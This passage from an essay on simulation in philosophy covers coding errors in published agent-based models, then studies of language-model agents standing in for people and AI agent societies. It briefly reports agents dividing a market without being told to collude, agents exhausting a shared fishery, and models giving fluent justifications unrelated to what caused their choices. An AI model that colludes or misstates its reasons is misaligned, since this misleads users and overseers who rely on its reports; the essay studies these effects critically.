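Weisberg and Muldoon had made their code available, and it contained the explanation. The control scientists stood still 98 per cent of the time in the desert.

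The followers had a different problem. They were supposed to move to a neighbouring square that someone had visited if it was *more* significant than their own, but the program tested whether it was *at least as* significant. Suppose a follower alone in the desert steps onto a new square, where the only visited neighbour is the square it has just left. Both have a significance of 0, so the follower steps back and then moves between the two squares for ever. Only followers who started beside a hill had much chance of climbing it. This explains another strange result in the original article, where populations of 200 followers seldom found both peaks but took only 56 steps on average when they did.

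Alexander and colleagues corrected the followers' rule and counted what each type of scientist discovered. A hundred followers explored 23 per cent of the significant squares in 1,000 steps. When 50 mavericks joined them, the followers explored 21 per cent. The whole community explored more only because the mavericks explored 19 per cent themselves. When 50 mavericks worked among 400 followers, the mavericks explored only 12 per cent. The claim that mavericks stimulate followers therefore depended on the error, but mavericks were still good explorers after the correction.

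Correcting the code didn't settle whether a mixed community is better for science. Alexander and colleagues also showed that communities with only one type of scientist could sometimes outperform mixed ones, if that type used a strategy Weisberg and Muldoon hadn't considered. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, objected that the original model implied every scientist should be a maverick, and attributed this to implausible modelling choices. In her own landscape model, dividing the work between the two types does help, with one restriction.

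### A model of trust that others couldn't rebuild

An unstated assumption can matter as much as a wrong symbol. In 2002 Michael Macy and Yoshimichi Sato used a simulation to explain why Americans are more likely than Japanese people to trust strangers. Their 1,000 agents lived in neighbourhoods and could deal with neighbours or with strangers in an open market. Agents learned to judge which strangers to trust when they moved between neighbourhoods fairly often, but trust collapsed when they moved too often. Macy and Sato suggested that higher mobility might explain Americans' greater trust, and warned that this trust might not last.

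Will and Hegselmann (2008), in *A Replication That Failed*, wrote their own program from the published description, though they had to guess what it meant in several places. In their version, moderate mobility also increased trust, but trust didn't collapse at the highest level of mobility. Macy and Sato (2008), in *Reply to Will and Hegselmann*, admitted they should have written "newcomers" instead of "strangers" in one place, and that they hadn't mentioned rounding down the number of neighbourhoods. They also said their results were only existence proofs, showing how mobility *could* explain the difference between the two countries.

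Macy and Sato then supplied their code. Will (2009), in *Resolving a Replication That Failed*, found that the code contained an assumption their article never mentioned and they probably hadn't intended. Agents who moved to a new neighbourhood didn't revise their readiness to enter the market until they had spent a full round there. Will's results were close to the published ones when he included this delay, but mobility had no effect on trust in strangers when he removed it.

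In a second reply, Macy and Sato accepted the correction but argued it strengthened their theory. Will had kept their original learning rate of 1, the highest possible. When they reduced it to 0.5, so that each experience had half the effect, trust nearly doubled as the mobility rate rose from 0 to 0.2, then declined. In the original model, the decline had begun only at 0.9, well above real mobility rates, which are below 0.3 in all OECD countries. They said they would use Will's version if they were publishing the article now.

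The new model is simpler and its turning point is more realistic. But Macy and Sato changed the learning rate after the original effect disappeared, and they give no evidence that people learn at a rate closer to 0.5 than to 1. Their explanation is still possible, but the simulation gives little reason to believe it.

### Whether experiments and intuitions are just as opaque

Mayo-Wilson and Zollman know of both cases and don't think that coding errors are a reason to abandon simulation. They argue that critics would have to show that such errors are more common than equivocations and fallacies in ordinary philosophical writing, and they see no reason to believe this. They add that errors in published code are easier to detect and correct. The followers' error supports this last point, since it comes down to one identifiable symbol. But the correction appeared six years after the original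 article, and nobody could have found the symbol by reading the article alone, whereas readers can find an equivocation in the text itself.

They also reply that experiments and intuitions are opaque too. Experimenters can share all their data without showing why the experiment came out as it did, and readers have to trust the detectors and laboratory assistants. People often judge that an act is wrong, or that an object is art, without being able to explain why. If philosophers accept thought experiments that rely on such judgements, it seems unfair to reject simulations for being opaque.

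Comparing simulations with experiments is a good answer to people who won't believe a result until someone explains it. Doctors knew that aspirin relieved pain long before they knew how. The comparison is a weaker answer to people who worry that the program is wrong. An experiment may reveal that the experimenters have a mistaken idea of how people learn to trust, because the people in the laboratory still learn in their own way, but modellers with the same mistaken idea build it into their agents.

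Readers of Thomson's violinist example can consult their own judgement and reject the argument if they disagree with hers, but readers of Weisberg and Muldoon's article had to trust its report of what the followers did. A moral intuition is also usually a starting point for an argument, so nobody expects it to have steps. A simulation's result is supposed to follow from the model's assumptions, and readers can reasonably ask whether it does.

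Opacity alone is therefore a poor reason to exclude simulations from philosophy, and Humphreys never suggested excluding them from science. But a result people can follow is still better than one they can't. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman themselves call it bad practice to report results in detail without explaining why the model produced them.

### What the remedies cure

Publishing the code lets others check whether the program matches its description. Both errors above were found this way. An online library of models now holds *Replicating the Macy & Sato Model*, which includes versions with and without the disputed assumption, so anyone can compare them. But somebody has to read the code, because running a faulty program again only repeats the fault. Published code also does little to explain why a result occurs.

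In an independent reimplementation, a second team writes a new program from the description without using the original code. Two teams are unlikely to type the same wrong symbol, so matching results are good evidence that the result follows from the description, even if nobody has checked every step. If the results differ, nobody can tell at first which program is wrong. Will and Hegselmann couldn't tell whether they had found an error or misread the article until they saw the code. Reimplementation also won't reveal a false assumption in the description, because both teams will include it.

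Switching assumptions off one at a time helps to explain a result by showing what it depends on, but it can mislead when assumptions interact. In the trust model with a learning rate of 1, removing the newcomers' delay removes the effect of mobility, so the delay looks essential, but with a learning rate of 0.5, the effect appears without the delay. A careful modeller therefore has to test combinations as well. A model with ten assumptions that can each be on or off has 1,024 versions, and switching them off one at a time tests only ten besides the original.

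A proof can answer all three complaints at once. One example is Huttegger's proof of what Skyrms had first found by simulation, that agents can arrive at a shared code. For the signalling game with only two codes, a proof is short. If x and y are again the shares of senders and receivers who use "ka" for true, a randomly chosen pair understand each other with probability

u = xy + (1 − x)(1 − y).

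When both sides want to communicate, the replicator equations for x and y then give

du/dt = x(1 − x)(2y − 1)² + y(1 − y)(2x − 1)².

Neither term can be negative, so communication never gets worse. If both populations start with some users of each code, communication stops improving only when everyone uses the same code or when each population is split exactly in half. The even split is unstable, and the populations approach it only if x + y starts at exactly 1. If the sum starts larger, everyone ends up using "ka" for true, and if it starts smaller, everyone ends up using the reverse code.

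A reader can check every line of the proof, and there is no program that could be wrong. The algebra also shows why the result holds. Senders switch to whichever code most receivers understand, receivers switch to whichever code most senders use, and each switch makes understanding more likely. The proof also covers the case where two shares add up to exactly 1, which simulations would almost certainly miss because shares picked at random practically never do.

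Proofs can contain mistakes too, and Mayo-Wilson and Zollman note that published proofs often have large gaps that specialists must fill. Modellers also seldom find a proof once their agents have memories, friends and different beliefs, which is when the results are hardest to follow.

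## Agents that reason in language, and simulations built from them

Suppose Tom promises to help Sally move house and then stays at home. In the model of promising, he has broken a promise, and he loses future trust if anyone finds out. A real person might insist that he only promised to try, or offer to paint her kitchen instead, and their friends might argue about whether that was good enough. A programmer could write a rule for each of these responses, but people would soon think of others.

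Hand-written agents can choose only among options that a programmer has listed. This matters little in Granovetter's riot model, where people either join or don't, but it matters more in a simulation of a moral principle, because people argue about what a principle covers, reinterpret it to suit themselves and propose alternatives. Arguing well also requires some idea of what the other person believes and would accept, which Carley and Newell couldn't build into their agents.

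Large language models give modellers another way to simulate agents. A large language model is a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works. The model splits the text so far into short pieces called tokens, turns them into lists of numbers, and passes these through many layers of calculation to get a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. People have written down many promises, excuses and compromises, so a model trained on their writing can produce a compromise that no programmer listed as an option.

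### From a language model to an agent

A language model on its own only continues text. Haase and Pokutta (2025), in *Beyond Static Responses*, use email to show how an agent differs from a bare model. A bare model can summarise a message when asked. An agent also has a memory, a goal and access to a calendar, so it can watch the inbox, notice that two meetings clash and write to the people involved without being asked.

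In a simulation, the program takes every agent through the same cycle again and again. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution*, built a society of prehistoric hunter-gatherers that works like this:

1. The researchers write a role description, such as that of someone who cares only about relatives, and add the rules of the world.
2. At each step, the program gives the agent a written report of what it can observe, including the plants and animals available, the health of the other agents and what they have done recently.
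3. The agent updates its memory. Zhou and colleagues organised these notes by person and animal, not by date, because their early trials suggested that the model then reasoned better.
4. The model generates a plan in words, checks it against the facts and the role description, and chooses an action such as hunting, sharing food, sending a message or robbing someone. If the rules of the world don't allow the action, the program asks for another.
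5. Ordinary code works out the effect on the shared world.

A robbery, for example, costs the robber 1 health point, and its chance of success is

0.5 + I + 0.4 tanh(d / S)

where d is the robber's strength minus the victim's, I and S are parameters, and tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The program keeps the result between 0.1 and 0.9. If I is 0, a robber has an even chance against an equal.

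Apart from how the agents choose their actions, the simulation is therefore an ordinary agent-based model. A reader can check the robbery formula, but nobody can write out the rule an agent uses to decide to rob. Modellers who use language-model agents lose much of the advantage Mayo-Wilson and Zollman saw in explicit rules, but their agents can do things nobody planned.

### Models of people and samples of AI agents

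Researchers use these simulations to study two populations. Zhou and colleagues want to learn about humans and use models as stand-ins for them, so the results are informative only if the models behave like humans in the respects that matter.

Other researchers want to know how AI agents will behave when large numbers of them trade, negotiate and exchange messages. Suppose a company runs a few hundred of its own negotiating agents in a test market to find out how they will treat one another. Unlike the agents in Granovetter's model, these belong to the population the company is asking about, so the run resembles an experiment on a sample. The company has to show that the test agents have the same model, instructions, tools and incentives as the agents in use, and that the test market resembles the real one, but it doesn't have to show that its agents resemble people.

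### Morality among simulated hunter-gatherers

Zhou and colleagues based their agents' morals on the philosopher Peter Singer's idea that moral concern can expand from oneself to one's family and then to society. Selfish agents care only about themselves, and kin-focused agents care about their relatives. Reciprocal agents care about anyone who shows the same concern for others, while universal agents care about everyone and reject all violence.

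Selfishness was hard to define. A purely selfish agent has no interest in having children, so its type would disappear after one generation. If it cared about its children, it would count as kin-focused instead. The researchers settled on defining selfish agents as ones that try to have many offspring and then ignore them, as many fish do.

Each run began with eight agents, two of each type, and GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from OpenAI, made all their choices.

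| Setting | Types that did best | Zhou and colleagues' explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can see one another's moral type, and interaction is cheap | Kin-focused | They avoided quarrels over sharing food and had children early |
| Interaction is expensive | Selfish | The others spent too long negotiating and too little time finding food |
| Moral types are hidden | Kin-focused and universal | Reciprocal agents punished cheats, and others mistook them for selfish agents |

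The result with hidden types is the most useful of the three. Tit for tat also punishes defectors, but the simple programs it met responded to its moves without inferring its motives. Zhou and colleagues' agents had to guess why someone had attacked, and they often guessed wrong. A modeller could add such mistakes to a much simpler model and test how common they must be before reciprocity stops benefiting the agents that use it.

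The runs don't support much stronger conclusions about how morality evolved. With only two founders of each type, luck can decide which types survive. If every founder had a 50 per cent chance of dying childless, whatever its morals, each type would have a one-in-four chance of disappearing with its founders, and the chance of losing at least one of the four types this way would be about 68 per cent. Zhou and colleagues describe their experiments as examples of what the platform can do and don't claim to have settled the effect of any single factor.

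The researchers claim that agreement with established theories, such as the theory that altruism first evolved among relatives, validates the simulation. This is weak evidence, because GPT-4.1-mini almost certainly learned from text that discusses those theories. When an agent with a kin-focused role starves itself to feed its children, we can't tell whether the model has captured something about parents or is repeating what people have written about them. The role descriptions also explain part of the outcome. Universal agents escaped suspicion because they never attacked anyone, which the researchers had written into their role.

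### Evidence that models can stand in for people

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, make the best-known case for using language models in place of human subjects. The largest test they describe covered 70 experiments on representative samples of Americans. They report that GPT-4 predicted 91 per cent of the variation in the experiments' average effects, after an adjustment for measurement error.

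In another study they cite, researchers interviewed 1,052 people for one to two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model. The model then predicted people's survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. For example, if someone repeated 80 per cent of their answers, the model would get about 68 per cent right.

Anthis and colleagues think that researchers can already use such simulations for pilot studies and exploration, where finding an interesting possibility matters more than avoiding false alarms, and that wider use may follow as models improve. This use seems close to what philosophers want from a possibility result. If trust collapses in a society of language models, that shows only that trust can collapse among agents of some kind. To conclude that it can collapse in the same way among people, we need a reason to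 think that the models are enough like people.

Both tests also concern individuals who answer questions alone, and an error that hardly matters in a survey can change what a group does. In Granovetter's crowd, a slightly narrower spread of thresholds could shrink a riot from nearly 100 people to about six. A modeller who replaced people with agents that had the same average threshold but varied less could therefore predict a small riot when the real one would be large, and checking only the average would not reveal the error.

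### How the stand-ins differ from people

Language models seem to vary less than people. Anthis and colleagues describe a game in which two players each ask for between 11 and 20 points and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one point less than the other gets 20 extra. Someone who expects the other player to ask for 20 should ask for 19, someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. People make a wide range of choices, with a median of 17. The models in a 2024 study almost always chose 19 or 20, so they were more uniform than people and worse at predicting how others would reason, which is an ability language models are supposed to supply.

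*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) links the lack of variety among simulated agents to models' tendency to give the most probable response. If 60 per cent of people would forgive a certain broken promise and every agent gives the most likely answer, all of them will forgive it. Giving each agent a detailed life history helps, which is one reason Anthis and colleagues recommend long interviews.

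Companies also train their models to be helpful assistants, which can make the models too agreeable. Anthis and colleagues report that GPT-4 was more trusting than people in experiments and, unlike people, became more trusting when told to trust the other player. A society of such agents would be a poor test of Hobbes's state of nature.

Another worry is that models have already read about the famous experiments. A model that has seen hundreds of descriptions of the prisoner's dilemma could reproduce the published results and still predict poorly in a situation nobody has studied. Anthis and colleagues say that researchers have tested simulations mainly with the most established methods and the most studied populations, and that simulations need to be accurate beyond these. Researchers can test for memorization by asking a model to predict experimental results that appeared only after its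 training ended. Philosophers have a particular problem here, because they usually imagine societies about which no data exist.

Fan and colleagues found some evidence that models recognise a textbook experiment. They studied the ultimatum game, in which one player offers to share 100 tokens and the other either accepts the offer or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. When a language model played, the concepts most active inside it included some about game theory and negotiation, and one about describing procedures in research studies. Fan and colleagues take the game theory and negotiation concepts as a sign that the agents understood the game, but we would equally expect those concepts to be active if the model had recognised a well-known experiment.

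Small changes in wording can also alter what agents do. Fan and colleagues asked 40 agents to choose between 50 tokens for certain and a gamble that paid n tokens half the time. Someone who cared only about the average payoff would switch to the gamble when n exceeded 100, and the agents switched at about 125. Describing them as "barely risky" made no difference, but describing them as "slightly risky" made them take the gamble when n was only 20 to 25, so they gave up 50 tokens for a gamble worth about 10 to 12 on average. This effect of a single adverb would be hard to predict, and a philosopher who wrote only one role description would miss it.

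### Convincing talk and hidden reasons

Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, argue that researchers often mistake convincing role-play for validation. A model can sound like a voter but decide differently from one when the costs or available information change. They say much of the literature presents a few selected conversations as evidence of realism and reports little about how results vary from run to run.

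They also object to treating a society as a set of conversations. The same people can behave very differently under another voting rule or on a website that ranks posts another way. The order in which agents act, and what each of them sees first, can matter more than anything they say. In Zhou and colleagues' results, for example, the cost of interaction alone determined whether selfish or kin-focused agents took over.

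Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought*, give the example of a simulated town meeting about flood insurance. Agents playing rural residents, planners, coastal residents and low-income renters all end up supporting the same subsidy. They talk about equity and resilience but never mention displaced tenants or local taxes. The agreement could come from the model's tendency to produce moderate, acceptable answers, even though each speech may sound sensible. A philosopher who simulated a debate about when people may break promises might find a consensus for the same reason.

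Language-model agents write down their reasons at every step, which seems to be an advantage over human subjects. Zhou and colleagues say this gives researchers transparent access to the agents' decisions. Li and colleagues disagree, because a model may produce a fluent justification that has little to do with what caused its choice. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026), a study of how well models simulate people's susceptibility to misinformation, lists a related problem: answers that look accurate but don't reflect the social processes behind people's answers.

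Li and colleagues accept that people also make up reasons afterwards, but say that people's justifications still draw on their memories, values and beliefs about causes, whereas a model's may draw only on patterns in language. How much this matters depends on the question. A study of why people come to distrust one another needs agents that lose trust for similar reasons, but a pilot study meant only to show which arguments might come up does not.

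### Steering an agent from inside

Fan and colleagues tried to get around unreliable explanations by using two techniques to examine the calculations inside Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model whose internal numbers researchers can read and change.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that breaks the model's internal activity into many separate features, of which only a few are active at once. The one they used has 65,536 features, and another language model had labelled each of them with a short description. A probe is simpler. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers h, while it made safe and risky choices, and found the direction w that best separated the two. They could then make the model more inclined to take risks by replacing h with

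h + λw

where w has length 1 and λ sets the strength of the push.

Strengthening two risk-related features in the autoencoder gave much finer control than changing an adverb. Agents began to switch to the gamble at about 75 tokens with a moderate boost, and at about 65 to 70 with a stronger one. Prompts containing worked examples did no better in the lottery, where the switching point stayed between 97 and 101 tokens regardless of how many examples showed the risky choice. But in the ultimatum game, similar prompts gradually moved the smallest acceptable offer from about 10 tokens to about 40.

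This is an improvement for anyone who wants to vary one trait while holding the rest of an agent fixed. But a label may not describe what a feature does. When the agents listed uses for a brick, one of the most active features was labeled "The Russian word for brick". The researchers' own labels can also mislead. They counted accepting an offer in the ultimatum game as altruistic, but a selfish player would accept any offer above zero. The researchers also steered single agents making single choices, so nobody knows whether a trait set this way would persist through a long argument with other agents.

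### Experiments on societies of AI agents

Several of these objections no longer apply when researchers want to study AI agents themselves. If the agents are all alike or too trusting, that is a trait of the population rather than an error in the simulation. The wording of the instructions still affects the results, but researchers can use the instructions that real agents receive.

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment of this kind. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, see what the others caught, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons, but the stock collapses if fewer than 5 tons are left. The group can catch 50 tons a month indefinitely, which is 10 tons per agent. If each agent takes 12 tons a month instead, 40 tons remain after the first month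 and grow to 80. After the second month, 20 tons remain and grow to 40, and in the third month the agents empty the lake. Each agent has caught 32 tons, compared with the 120 it could have caught in a year by taking 10 a month.

The researchers tested 15 models on this problem and on two others with the same mathematics, one about sheep on a pasture and one about factories on a river, running each model five times on each problem. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for 12 months in 8 of its 15 runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 7 and GPT-4 in only 1, and most of the smaller models used up everything in the first month. The models had presumably read about the tragedy of the commons, but this evidently didn't guarantee that they would avoid it. They also did better with fish than with sheep or pollution, although the numbers were equivalent.

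In another test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to establish a way of sharing before a newcomer arrived with instructions to maximise its own profit. The resource lasted the year in 5 runs out of 15, down from 8. Chance could easily produce a difference of three runs, but the catch was also divided much less equally. In one run the others talked the newcomer into taking less, which would have been impossible with a defector that followed hand-written rules.

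Piatti and colleagues also found that agents sustained the resource significantly better when their instructions asked them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), this instruction also tells the agents the sustainable threshold and warns that the resource will shrink if everybody exceeds it. The agents therefore received the answer to a calculation along with a moral principle. That answer, rather than universalisation, may explain much of the improvement, because Piatti and colleagues attributed most of the failures to the models' inability to work out the long-term effects of their actions. Giving other agents the same threshold without mentioning "everyone" would show how much the principle adds. Whatever the result, the instruction concerns consequences and isn't Kant's test of what a person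 can will.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their survival rates are weak evidence about current models. Results about AI agents can go out of date much faster than results about people. Later researchers have paid more attention to institutions. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse* (2026), which uses the same platform, cites recent studies of elected leaders, sanctions and reputation among language-model agents.

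### Conventions nobody chose

In 2025, Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli published a study of how conventions arise among language models. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) reports that populations of nearly identical agents in the study settled on one of two competing conventions without central direction, and that they developed strong collective biases even when the individual agents had none.

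An invented example shows how this could happen. Agents meet in pairs and want to use the same name for something, either A or B. An agent with no experience picks each name half the time. After a meeting in which the names don't match, users of A switch with probability a and users of B with probability b. If x is the share of agents who use A, and each agent has one meeting per round, the average change in x per round is

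(b − a) x (1 − x).

If a is 0.1 and b is 0.2, the share using A rises from half to more than 99 per cent after 50 rounds. Anyone who tested the agents before they met would see no bias, because it appears only in how they respond to a failure. Testing individuals can still reveal the bias here, but the tester would have to know what to look for.

Lee and colleagues point out that if real AI agents behave like this, testing each one for fairness before release won't ensure that a large group of them is fair. They also mention other group effects. In several studies, agents instructed to maximise profit divided a market between them without being told to collude, though many of these markets contained only two agents.

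### A proposed science of agent societies

Lee and colleagues argue that societies of AI agents deserve a science of their own and aren't merely models of human societies. They propose four conditions for a genuine agent society:

- Each agent pursues its own objective, or its user's, even when this conflicts with the aims of other agents or of the whole system. A planner, a programmer and a reviewer working on the same piece of software don't qualify.
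- The agents live under shared rules, with consequences for breaking them.
- The agents make their own decisions. Trading programs that execute a fixed strategy form, at most, a society of the firms that own them.
- There are many agents, and they interact over a long period.

By these standards, Lee and colleagues think no true agent society exists yet. Ashery and colleagues' agents had few individual objectives, and five agents around a lake are too few. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is large enough, and Li and Tao mention reports that its members have developed systems of government, currencies and even a religion. But Lee and colleagues point out that the public posts don't show how much the agents decided for themselves and how much their users told them to do.

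The conditions are useful as a list of what an experiment leaves out, especially since Lee and colleagues want researchers to vary them as parameters. They are less convincing as a definition. The fourth sets no minimum number of agents, and a two-agent market may be worth studying even if it isn't a society, because a real buyer and seller might each send an agent. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that meeting all four conditions makes it harder to trace a result to its cause. The best way to trace it is still to run the same agents many times with one rule changed, which no one can do with Moltbook.

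### Whether simulated agents could have interests

Experimenters can't ethically persuade a real town to stop keeping its promises, which was one reason to use a simulation. Saad (2023), in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, names three ways a simulated test could be ethically better than a real one. It could put the outside world at less risk, spare the participants suffering, or allow them to consent. But if simulated agents can suffer, a simulation may move the harm from real people to simulated ones.

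Nobody needs to worry that Granovetter's agents suffer, since each is only a threshold and a yes-or-no decision. That worry is harder to dismiss for Zhou and colleagues' agents, which have memories and children, ask for help, and sometimes starve. Their words are poor evidence of suffering, though, because a model trained on human writing and given the role of a starving parent would produce such words whether or not it felt anything. Saad thought it unclear whether machine learning produces the kind of system that can be conscious.

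He was less confident about the future. In 2023 he estimated a probability of about 60 per cent that simulations containing at least tens of thousands of conscious minds will become feasible, provided technological progress doesn't halt within the next century. If they do, he thought there was about a 40 per cent chance that people would run thousands of them without believing that they contained conscious minds. Multiplying the two gives 24 per cent. These are one philosopher's estimates, but someone who thought them ten times too high would still have a reason for caution.

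The number of agents makes the question more pressing. A modeller who runs a society of 10,000 agents 100 times creates a million agents. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that agents of this type can suffer, the study carries the same chance of making up to a million of them suffer. Few ethics committees would approve that risk for human subjects, although they would also consider how bad the suffering might be and what the study was for.

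An agent's consent to take part doesn't solve the problem, because the consent can come from the modeller's own description of the agent. If a modeller describes an agent as happy to go hungry for the sake of philosophy, it will probably agree.

Accuracy also conflicts with safety. Li and colleagues want agents that form and revise beliefs as people do, because agents that only talk like people are an unreliable guide to human societies. Saad notes that close similarity to the brain processes behind consciousness would be a reason to think a system is conscious. Some human-like reasoning may not involve those processes, so better agents won't necessarily be conscious. But a modeller who says the agents are accurate because they work like human minds can't then call them harmless by denying that similarity. Simulating a crowd with simple threshold rules avoids this problem, if such a model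 can answer the question.
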